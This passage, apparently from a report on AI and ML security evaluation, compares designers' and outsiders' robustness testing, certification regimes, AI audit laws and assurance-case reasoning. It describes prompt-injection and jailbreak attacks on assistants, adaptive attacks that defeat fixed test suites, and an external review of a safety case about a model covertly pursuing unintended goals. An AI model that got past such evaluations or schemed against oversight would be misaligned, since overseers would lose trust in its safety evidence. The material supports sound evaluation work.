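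A tester also gets little credit for breaking a single defense. *AutoAdvExBench* says that researchers typically don't consider this a contribution, and that published attack papers instead look for weaknesses that break many defenses at once. A defense whose reported accuracy is four points too high gives a specialist almost nothing to publish. Published custom attacks therefore probably overrepresent large failures relative to small corrections, so the average gap they show between reported and independently measured accuracy may be larger than the average for all defenses.

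These incentives affect which defenses people test more than they affect the results, since designers can check a claimed break on their own model.

A tester can still be unfair by attacking a poor copy of the defense or by giving the attacker more freedom than the designers allowed. Tramèr and colleagues avoided the second problem by keeping each paper's threat model. Croce and Hein used the designers' trained models when they could get them and otherwise retrained the defense from the designers' code, which could introduce errors.

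The Sabre dispute shows when such objections can explain a gap between reported and independent results. The designers said Carlini had tested a badly adjusted copy and that they had never claimed to resist an attack written for Sabre. Carlini replied that the paper had claimed an "adaptive" evaluation without redefining the term.

The complaint about the evaluator's copy of the defense was reasonable, but it no longer mattered once he broke a model the designers had trained themselves. A bug explains the gap between the published and independent results better than the disagreement over what counts as an "adaptive" attack. That disagreement could have explained the gap if his attack had been stronger than the designers', but the published number had already collapsed when he corrected the gradient in their own standard attack.

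### An experiment that could separate the causes

All comparisons of published and re-measured robustness are observational. Outsiders test later, with newer attacks, after reading the designers' result, and often on defenses they picked themselves. They also tend to have more practice at attacking and more to gain from a low number. Because these differences occur together, the existing data can't show how much the result would change if only the evaluator's identity changed.

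An experiment could separate them. The organizers would collect finished defenses before anyone had evaluated them, and fix the trained model, the test images and the threat model for each. Every defense would go to its own designers and to outside teams chosen at random. All the teams would get the same number of hours, the same computing budget and the same attack software, and none would see another's results. If A_t is the set of attacks that team t ran on a defense, and A_all is the set that all the teams ran on it, the team's error is:

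E_t = R(A_t) − R(A_all)

This is the number of percentage points by which the team overestimated the defense's robustness, compared with the best attack result anyone achieved. It can't be negative, because pooling attacks never raises the measured accuracy.

The outside teams should include attack specialists and people who have designed other defenses. If designers made larger errors on their own defense than on other people's, the cause would be their stake in the result or their familiarity with the defense, because their general skill would be the same in both cases. If specialists did better than designers did on other people's defenses, the cause would be skill. The organizers could also offer a randomly chosen half of the teams a reward for the lowest valid robustness figure. If designers did better when offered the reward, that would suggest they normally hold back, knowingly or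 not.

Nießl and colleagues did something similar for data-analysis methods, but one team ran all the tests, so the experiment varied the conditions but not the evaluator.

The experiment would need a manageable number of defenses. The gaps for the 25 CIFAR-10 models had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the difference between designers' and outsiders' errors varied that much, roughly 50 defenses would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points. Finding 50 design teams willing to hand over an untested defense would be harder. Teams that agreed would probably be unusually confident or careful, and they would know that others were checking their work, so the experiment might underestimate how much designers normally overstate their defenses' robustness.

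## What security and safety certification require of evaluators

Makers of smart cards, industrial control systems and cars also benefit when their own products pass evaluation. Over several decades, these industries have developed rules for who must check a product and what the checker must do. In security certification, an outside laboratory attacks the product, and the rules set how strong an attacker it must imitate. Safety standards often let a company's own staff do the checking, but they require a more independent assessor as the possible harm grows. Lawmakers have begun to borrow from both for AI laws, although the audits these laws require don't always include an attack on the model.

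### Claims, laboratory and certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as smart cards, operating systems and network devices. The developer or another sponsor requests and pays for the evaluation, and an accredited laboratory carries it out. A certification body, usually a government agency, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.

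The developer first writes a Security Target. Common Criteria (2022) requires it to describe what the laboratory will evaluate, which threats the product must withstand, and what the developer assumes about the product's surroundings. For example, a firewall's maker might claim that it blocks unauthorized traffic as long as only trustworthy administrators can change its settings. The laboratory would then not count an attack by a dishonest administrator against the firewall.

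An evaluation may cover a whole product or one chip inside it, and the standard warns against presenting an evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. A customer who turns on an option that the evaluated instructions forbid is also using a configuration the laboratory never approved. Readers of a certificate therefore have to find out what the test covered, as they do with the commissioned test of Claude Code.

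In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory examines the developer's documents and tests, then tries to break the product. Its evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a presentation by the evaluation company atsec, describes this methodology as the minimum that evaluators must do.

### How strong an attacker the laboratory imitates

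The part of the evaluation closest to a robustness test is vulnerability analysis, which has the code AVA_VAN and five levels.

| Level | What the laboratory searches | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the developer's design documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also the source code or circuit design | Enhanced-basic |
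| AVA_VAN.4 | The same material, more methodically | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same material, with the most rigorous search | High |

To decide which attacker could carry out a given attack, the laboratory adds up points for what the attack requires:

Attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge of the product + access + equipment

Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) one month (4 points), with easy access to the product (1 point), public information and ordinary equipment (0 points each). The total is 11. Totals from 10 to 13 count as enhanced-basic, so a product with this weakness can pass AVA_VAN.2 but fails AVA_VAN.3. If the attack took two months instead of one, it would score 14, which counts as moderate, and the product could pass AVA_VAN.3 as well. (Smart cards have a separate points table.)

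A certificate can cover a product with a weakness that the laboratory knows about. According to a note from FMV, the Swedish government agency that runs the country's certification body, an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation wouldn't consider attacks that require moderate or higher attack potential. The evaluator has to report only those remaining weaknesses that an attacker with enhanced-basic potential could exploit.

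Athalye, Carlini and Wagner objected to such limits on the attacker's effort when they tested image defenses. One advantage of a limit is that the reader knows how much effort the laboratory had to consider. Most defense papers name an attack and a number of steps, but a reader can't judge from these how much skill or time it would take to find a better attack.

Under Common Criteria, keeping a product's design secret can also help it pass, because an attack that requires confidential design information can gain up to 11 points. In machine learning, researchers who test image defenses normally assume that the attacker already knows the design. Knowing the design can make attacks more successful, as it did for MELON.

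The points also depend on judgment. A "proficient" attacker counts for 3 points and an "expert" for 6, and two laboratories could reasonably disagree about which an attack needs.

### FIPS 140-3 and fixed requirements

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores secret keys. The tests are organized similarly. The developer hires an accredited laboratory, which sends its results to a validation program that the US and Canadian governments run together. The program reviews the results and issues the certificate.

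The laboratory's task is narrower than under Common Criteria. The laboratory mostly checks whether the module meets the same list of requirements as every other module of its kind. For instance, it gives the encryption functions known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones add physical protection, such as seals that show tampering and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens the case.

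This procedure leaves less room for a lenient evaluator, because two laboratories should get the same results. But it can miss a weakness that nobody thought to put on the list. AutoAttack has the same advantage and drawback. At the higher levels of Common Criteria, a laboratory is supposed to work more like the specialists who write a new attack for each defense.

### Independence that rises with the stakes

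Safety standards specify how independent the evaluator must be of the people who did the work. They don't specify how strong an attacker the evaluator must imitate, because they deal mainly with accidents.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It rates them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A system that is rarely needed must work more than 90% of the times it is needed at SIL 1, and more than 99.99% at SIL 4. The table shows the assessor required at each level, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by Yokogawa, which carries out such assessments.

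| Level | Must work more than | Minimum assessor | Preferred assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 90% of the time | Independent person | – |
| SIL 2 | 99% | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | 99.9% | Independent department | Independent organization |
| SIL 4 | 99.99% | Independent organization | – |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide based partly on IEC 61508, defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase being assessed. This requirement is weaker than the term suggests, because an engineer who worked on a different phase of the same project might qualify.

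Even an "independent organization" may belong to the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces official guidance that a company can use its own staff if they have the necessary skills and are separate from the main developers in management and other resources. The guidance adds that some companies may have to hire outsiders even for the lowest level. In a firm with five engineers, for example, all five might have worked on the system.

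The assessor mostly examines evidence that other people produced. Yokogawa's list includes checking that the developers completed all their checks, that everyone involved was competent, that the system meets its requirements, and that no safety problems remain open. At least one assessment must take place before a plant starts up. This work can catch an omission or an error, but it doesn't require anyone to invent new ways to make the system fail.

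ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has similar grades. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an explanation for engineers, describes four:

- **I0:** The check is recommended but not compulsory. If the company does it, a different person from the one who did the work must carry it out.
- **I1:** The check is compulsory, and a different person must carry it out.
- **I2:** The checker must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior.
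- **I3:** The checker must come from a different department or organization, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

The required grade rises with the risk rating of the car part. The standard also separates three kinds of check. A confirmation review covers key documents, and a functional safety audit checks whether the developers followed the required process. Only a functional safety assessment evaluates whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. A company could therefore pass the audit with a well-documented process and a poor design, and the same could happen under an AI law that requires only an audit.

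### One scale of independence

These rules can be combined into a single scale that also covers the evaluations of machine learning defenses.

| Level | Evaluator | Equivalent in the standards | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The designers | – | Sabre's published figures |
| 1 | Another person in the same team | IEC independent person; ISO I0 and I1 | – |
| 2 | A different team with a different direct superior | ISO I2 | – |
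| 3 | A separately managed part of the same company | IEC independent department, sometimes organization; ISO I3 | Google DeepMind researchers attacking Google's Model Armor |
| 4 | An outside body that the developer pays | Common Criteria and FIPS laboratories | Trajectory Labs testing Claude Code |
| 5 | An outside body with no commercial tie to the developer | – | Croce and Hein running AutoAttack |

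The equivalents are approximate. An IEC independent person may come from outside the team, and the evaluators of Model Armor also included people from outside Google. The scale doesn't measure skill, effort or access to the product. A level 5 evaluator may have only the paper, while a colleague at level 1 has the trained model and can ask its designers questions.

Nor does level 5 mean that the evaluator has no stake in the result, as the AutoAttack study showed.

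Two evaluations at the same level may deserve different amounts of trust, because the levels do not account for supervision. A Common Criteria laboratory and a private firm that a developer hires outside any certification scheme are both at level 4, but only the laboratory has to satisfy a certification body.

### A flaw in certified chips

In 2017, researchers led by a Czech university group showed that a family of certified security chips made by Infineon had been producing weak keys. Other companies had put the chips into laptops, identity cards and login devices. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers named the attack ROCA.

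The keys were for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key is based on two large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes their product, and the key is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from it. Infineon's software generated each prime p in the form:

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

Here k and a are random whole numbers, and M is the product of many small primes (the first 126 for the common 2,048-bit keys). The formula saves time because it never gives a number divisible by any of those primes, so the chip has fewer candidates to reject.

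It also makes the primes much easier to guess. Dividing an ordinary large prime by 210 (2 · 3 · 5 · 7) can leave any of 48 remainders, but dividing one of Infineon's primes always leaves one of the same 12. The product of two such primes has the same property, so anyone can recognize a weak key from its public part. With all 126 small primes instead of four, the pattern excludes so many possibilities that an attacker can find the secret primes.

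The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) quotes the researchers' estimates of how long it takes to break a key. On one processor core, a 1,024-bit key takes less than three months and a 2,048-bit key takes less than 100 years, or half that on average. An attacker who rented 1,000 cores could break a 2,048-bit key in about five weeks at most. The researchers had held back their method to give people time to replace their keys, but the blog describes an attempt to reconstruct it from the few details already public. The weakness apparently did little immediate harm, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that state officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

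CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary by the security company RSA, adds that the chip and its software were certified to EAL 5+ and a related security module to EAL 4+. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) are packages of Common Criteria requirements, numbered from 1 to 7. For smart-card chips, the plus sign usually means that the developer added AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

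Infineon's numbers were prime, and the keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a FIPS comparison with known answers would find nothing wrong. The Common Criteria result is more worrying because a laboratory at the higher levels is supposed to look for weaknesses that aren't on any list. The remainders would have revealed the flaw after a few dozen keys, but someone had to think of checking them, and RSA calls the flaw subtle.

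ROCA shows that a serious weakness can survive years of certification at level 4 and that evaluators at level 5 can find it, but not how often this happens. Nobody publishes a comparable account of the weaknesses that laboratories found and developers fixed before the products went on sale, so certification may have prevented many failures that outsiders never heard about.

### When developers choose and pay their laboratory

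Because the developer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, a strict laboratory risks losing customers to a lenient one. The developer also has little reason to look for the most inventive evaluator, since most buyers see only the certificate and its level.

Supporters of the system can point to three safeguards. The first is accreditation, which requires a laboratory to show that it has competent staff and sound procedures. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can no longer do this work, which gives it a reason to evaluate carefully. But accreditation is better evidence that a laboratory can search thoroughly than that it did so for a particular client.

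The certification body also reviews each evaluation and can refuse the certificate. The review should catch missing tests and unsupported conclusions. It is less likely to reveal an attack the laboratory never thought of, because the reviewers work largely from the laboratory's report.

Re-evaluation helps when attacks improve, because a laboratory can try techniques that didn't exist when it first examined the product. This matters for machine learning too. But re-evaluation is most useful after someone has published the attack. In the case of ROCA, certified devices had the flaw for at least five years before outsiders reported it.

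ROCA is poor evidence that payment made a laboratory lenient, because both certification systems missed the flaw and an honest evaluator could easily have missed it too. Measuring the effect of payment would require sending the same products to laboratories that the developers chose and to laboratories chosen at random, then comparing the laboratories' findings.

### Attack or audit in AI rules

The table shows what the main AI rules require of evaluators, using the scale of independence from 0 to 5.

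| Rule | Start | Evaluator | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | December 2027 | Developer (0) | Must resist attacks, but no set test |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | December 2027 | Developer (0) or notified body (4) | The body tests if the developer's tests are inadequate |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Developer (0) | Required |
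| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (4 or 5) | Included in model evaluations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Outside auditor (4) | Not required of the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Registered auditor (4) | Not required |
| Companies' pledges | Voluntary | Embedded outside evaluators (4 or 5) | Depends on the agreement |

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not specify a minimum robust accuracy or what kind of attacker evaluators should simulate, so it leaves most of the detail to technical standards.

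Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. For certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the developer may do so only if it has applied recognized standards in full. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organization that an EU country has approved to examine products. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already exist for those products.

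The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

The Act has a separate rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as the ones behind leading chatbots. Article 55 requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require an outsider to do it. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test their models.

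The code makes two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable as long as few people have the skills, but it weakens the requirement most in areas with the fewest experts.

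### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and it went further by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

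The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

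The law's independence rules bar the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and have experience working with people who understand the safety of such models. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

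These rules remove the most direct incentive to give a favorable verdict, but an indirect one remains because the company still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year.

The larger limitation is that the auditor doesn't have to attack a model or rerun a safety test. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements and assess its internal controls. The company must describe in its published plan how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, but the law sets no minimum strength for those tests.

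Suppose a company promises in its plan to have a contractor test its chatbot's jailbreak defenses before each release. The contractor tries a fixed list of old attack prompts, none of them works, and managers review the result as promised. An auditor could truthfully report that the company followed its plan. The chatbot's defenses could still fail against adaptive attacks, as most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested did.

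Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is accurate for the company's procedures but less so for the robustness of its safeguards, since the auditor can use figures measured by the company or its contractors. A good auditor may still do more than the minimum. The law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, although the company may require them to work on its premises or forbid them to copy documents.

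### Auditors in California and evaluators inside companies

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the state's official summaries of the bill, a California state agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts audits covered by the law must be registered. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

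Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the rule would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. Without that wait, an auditor could be lenient with a company in the hope of working there later.

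The summaries of AB 1405 don't mention any duty to attack a model or any duty for developers to have an audit. It thus resembles laboratory accreditation without a list of required tests. Ramos, a journalist, reports that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

Some companies have promised outsiders more direct access than these laws require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

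Evaluators who work inside a company could test models before release and check whether a safeguard had changed since the last test, which outsiders usually can't do. But companies have only promised this access, and they can withdraw it because the law doesn't require it. Its value also depends on whether the evaluators are allowed to run their own attacks on the models, who pays them, and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's permission.

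## Whether assurance cases should require independent evaluators

Few laws require outsiders to test a model by attacking it, so the people who write or accept an assurance case mostly decide whose tests count as evidence. They can accept the designers' own robustness figure, ask for a second test by someone else, or reject any case without one. The choice matters most when no attack succeeds, because readers then have to trust the evaluator's skill and effort, whereas anyone can rerun an attack that worked.

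### A claim about an email assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant that reads customers' email and can send replies. To stop prompt injections that would make the assistant forward private data, the company adds a filter and writes an assurance case. A fragment of this invented case might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who emails a customer gets the assistant to leak private data in at most 2% of attempts. |
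| Argument | This holds if the measured rate is at most 2%, customers will use the same assistant that the testers attacked, and the testers would have found a much better attack if one existed. |
| Evidence | The filter's designers report that 10 of 1,000 attack emails succeeded, or 1%. |

The designers' figure supports only the condition about the measured rate. The company has to argue separately that the assistant is the same one that was tested and that the testers missed little.

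An assessor's job is to look for doubts about such a case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call these doubts defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as an outsider's attack that works 40% of the time. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, even if the claim happens to be true. The fragment is open to at least five undercutting defeaters:

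| Doubt | What would settle it | Does it take an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers used a fixed list of old attacks | An attack written for this filter | No, but it takes a skilled attacker |
| They tuned the filter on the same list | Attacks they have never seen | Someone else must write them and keep them secret |
| The company has updated the assistant since the test | The same attacks on the current version | No |
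| The testers lose money if the launch slips | Testers with no stake in the launch | Usually |
| Nobody knows how hard the testers tried | A log of hours and failed attacks | No |

Only two of the five doubts concern who ran the test, so requiring independent evaluators alone would leave the other three unresolved.

### What existing guidance asks for

Published guidance asks for some separation between designers and testers, but it generally stops short of requiring an outside organization to run the attacks.

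*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build an assurance case for a machine learning component, such as a pedestrian detector in a car. It requires the final checks on a model to be "sufficiently independent" of its development, in proportion to how critical the model is. The test data for a medical model might come from different hospitals than the training data, and for more critical models the testers may also have to come from another team or organization. The developers must not see the test data, because they could otherwise fix the model's behavior on those examples without fixing the general fault. The testers log how they prevented this and include the log as evidence in the assurance case.

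AMLAS is mainly about accidents and noise, such as blur from dirt on a camera lens. Hidden test data gives less protection against an attacker, who will look for inputs that nobody thought to include.

Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the argument. They want its authors to search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They also suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite claim, to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. They consider competent outside reviewers a good protection against this bias, but note that reviewers typically arrive late and look at the case only occasionally. Much of their method is therefore meant to make the authors challenge themselves throughout.

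*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on attackers. It describes a hypothetical developer who argues that safeguards keep novices from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. A red team, which attacks the system on the developer's behalf, tries to get forbidden answers. Its members may be employees, contractors or outside users. In the worked example, they are contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards and members of the public in a bounty program.

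Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, and bounty participants earn money only if they succeed. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer or gain much from the launch. The red team must know at least as much about the safeguards as a real misuser would. The developer may not train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the regular patching that customers' attacks would also trigger.

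The test produces a curve for each red team member that relates the number of harmful requests fulfilled to the hours spent. Members need only be more capable on average than novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This requirement fits their claim, which covers only novices, but a team that just meets it couldn't support a claim about expert attackers.

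### How much a passed test should count

Call a defense sound if the claim about it is true and weak if it is false. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the defense is sound, and let m be the probability that the evaluation misses a real weakness. If a sound defense always passes, the probability that a defense is sound after it has passed is:

P(sound | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) · m)

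If p = 0.2, then 20 of 100 defenses are sound and 80 are weak. All 20 sound defenses pass, and if m = 0.9, so do 72 of the weak ones. Only 20 of the 92 that pass, or 22%, are sound. The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Chance of missing a weakness (m) | Weak defenses that pass, of 80 | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 0.45 |
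| 0.1 | 8 | 0.71 |

If the evaluator misses 90% of weak defenses (m = 0.9), a pass raises the assessor's probability that a defense is robust only from 0.20 to 0.22. Even if the evaluator catches 90% of them, a defense that passes still has a 29% chance of being weak. For a pass to raise the assessor's probability to 0.95, the evaluator could miss only about 1.3% of weak defenses.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, which goes back to wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of a ratio:

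weight = log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

For a passed test, the ratio is 1/m, or about 1.1, 3.3 and 10 for the three rows of the table. It doesn't depend on p, so two assessors who disagree about how often defenses work can still agree on how informative a test was.

An evaluator's independence affects the result only through m. An outsider with little experience might miss 90% of weaknesses, while a skilled designer might miss 30%. But m also has to include weaknesses that the tester finds and doesn't report. Suppose designers find the weakness in 70% of weak defenses but report only half of those findings. Their m is then 0.65 rather than 0.3, and the belief that a defense is robust, given that it passed, falls from 0.45 to 0.28.

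Past re-evaluations can't determine m. In the 2018 study of nine image defenses, two claims (22%) survived, which matches the first row of the table, but p = 0.05 and m = 0.19 would also give 22%. The designers may have tested badly, or they may have tested fairly well but had mostly bad ideas. Giving evaluators a mix of sound defenses and defenses with known, unpublished flaws, then counting the flaws they miss, would estimate m more directly.

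The formula also assumes that a sound defense never fails an evaluation. A sound defense could fail an unfair test, but that error is easier to correct than a missed weakness, because the defense's designers have a strong incentive to check the attack.

### Two evaluators with the same tools

Suppose a second evaluator, who also misses 30% of weak defenses, tests the same defense and finds nothing. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives 0.09 and would raise the assessor's belief to 0.74. This is correct only if the second evaluator is just as good at catching the weaknesses that the first one missed. The general formula is:

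m(both) = m(first) · P(second misses | first missed)

If both evaluations use the same attack software and settings, the second will miss nearly everything the first missed, so the combined m stays close to 0.3 and belief close to 0.45.

Using different tools helps only partly, because some weaknesses are hard for every evaluator to find. Suppose half of the weak defenses have an obvious flaw, which each evaluator misses 10% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each misses 50% of the time. Each evaluator still misses 30% overall. Even if two evaluators work separately, both miss the flaw in 13% of weak defenses (half of 0.01 plus half of 0.25), and belief in the defense after two passes is 0.66.

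Software engineers ran into this problem when they hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. The other versions would outvote a faulty one, provided they didn't fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, they found that similar errors often appear in separately written versions, so extra versions may add some reliability but don't multiply it. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail.

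Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, expect the same of safety arguments, including those in which two teams analyze the same evidence without talking to each other. They also show why more evidence of one kind soon stops helping. If a reactor's protection system handles 4,603 random test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real demands. If they are only 99% sure of that condition, and count the claim as false whenever the condition is false, their doubt rises from 1% to about 2%, and further tests cannot bring it below 1%.

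For a defense under attack, this condition is much harder to believe, because attackers choose their inputs. A second evaluator is therefore most useful when they use different methods from the first. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, human participants broke scenarios that the automated search had not.

Assessors should be wary of taking such calculations further. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) worked through a seven-component fragment and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. It used two formulas from Assurance 2.0 that the framework's creators now consider too pessimistic for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) still finds numbers useful, but as subjective judgments that people add after checking the logic. *Defeater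 Cards* (2026) warns that authors can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous. The belief formula is safer for comparing two tests than for deciding whether to launch a product.

### Reasons to require outsiders

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature in which Raji, Anderljung, Mökander, their colleagues and others argue that evidence about an AI system is credible only if outsiders can examine the system independently of its developer. The belief formula supports a narrower version of this view. When most defenses turn out to be weak, passing a test is only weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator was very likely to find any weakness. Designers' own tests have often missed weaknesses that specialists then found.

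Confirmation bias is another reason to require independent evaluation. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of what can happen when people writing an assurance case set out only to prove their claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit task is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

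*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

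The need for stealth rested on DeepMind's premise that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this and looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, though an accident is only indirect evidence of what a model could do on purpose.

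The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in its safety case and hadn't explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google. Insiders can easily overlook such gaps because they already know, or think they know, what the words mean.

This is good evidence for outside review of an argument, but weaker evidence for requiring outside attacks, because the reviewers analyzed DeepMind's tests and didn't attack the model. They also weren't neutral about the value of reviews, since their contact author, Stephen Barrett, had recommended reviews the year before.

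### Objections to a requirement

Designers know their system best. An outsider can spend weeks on installation problems or test a badly adjusted copy, as Sabre's designers complained. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses licensed bodies for checking AI systems, accepts that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough.

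A requirement for outside tests doesn't stop developers from running their own, and an assessor can pool both sets of attacks. Developers can also share what they know with the outside evaluators. The reviewers of DeepMind's case want developers to describe the system, where it will run and how it could cause harm. They recommend that reviewers also work out for themselves how it could cause harm, then compare their list with the developers'. This is sensible because an outsider who works only from the developers' list may search only where the developers have already looked.

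**Skilled evaluators are scarce.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that companies may have trouble finding qualified ones. If every product needed an independent evaluation, many companies would hire whoever was available. A pass from an evaluator with m = 0.9 would barely change an informed assessor's mind, but the company could still advertise that its product had passed an independent test.

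This is a serious objection to a universal rule, but less serious for a rule that reserves skilled evaluators for the products that could do the most harm and relies on standard automated attacks for the rest. Steady demand would also give more people a reason to learn the skill, although that would take years.

A thorough evaluator may need the model's parameters, details of its safeguards or access to internal systems, and a leak could help real attackers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites work by Casper and colleagues, who found that sending prompts and reading the answers is insufficient for many rigorous audits. A company therefore can't avoid this risk just by giving evaluators the same access as customers.

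*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that both sides agree on access rights before the review begins, along with security measures that limit access to what is necessary and help detect misuse. It acknowledges that companies may find the security burden hard to predict and that extra requests could delay a review. Evaluators can publish how often an attack works and withhold the attack until the company has fixed the weakness, much as the researchers who discovered the ROCA flaw held back their method.

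*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that evaluators who probe a model may lose access to it or receive legal threats. Longpre and colleagues have therefore called for a safe harbor, meaning legal and contractual protection for such research.

**Outside evaluations take a lot of work and go out of date quickly.** The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, even though it included no new attacks on the model. It was published in April 2026 and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. By that summer, FAR.AI was testing Gemini 3.1 Pro.

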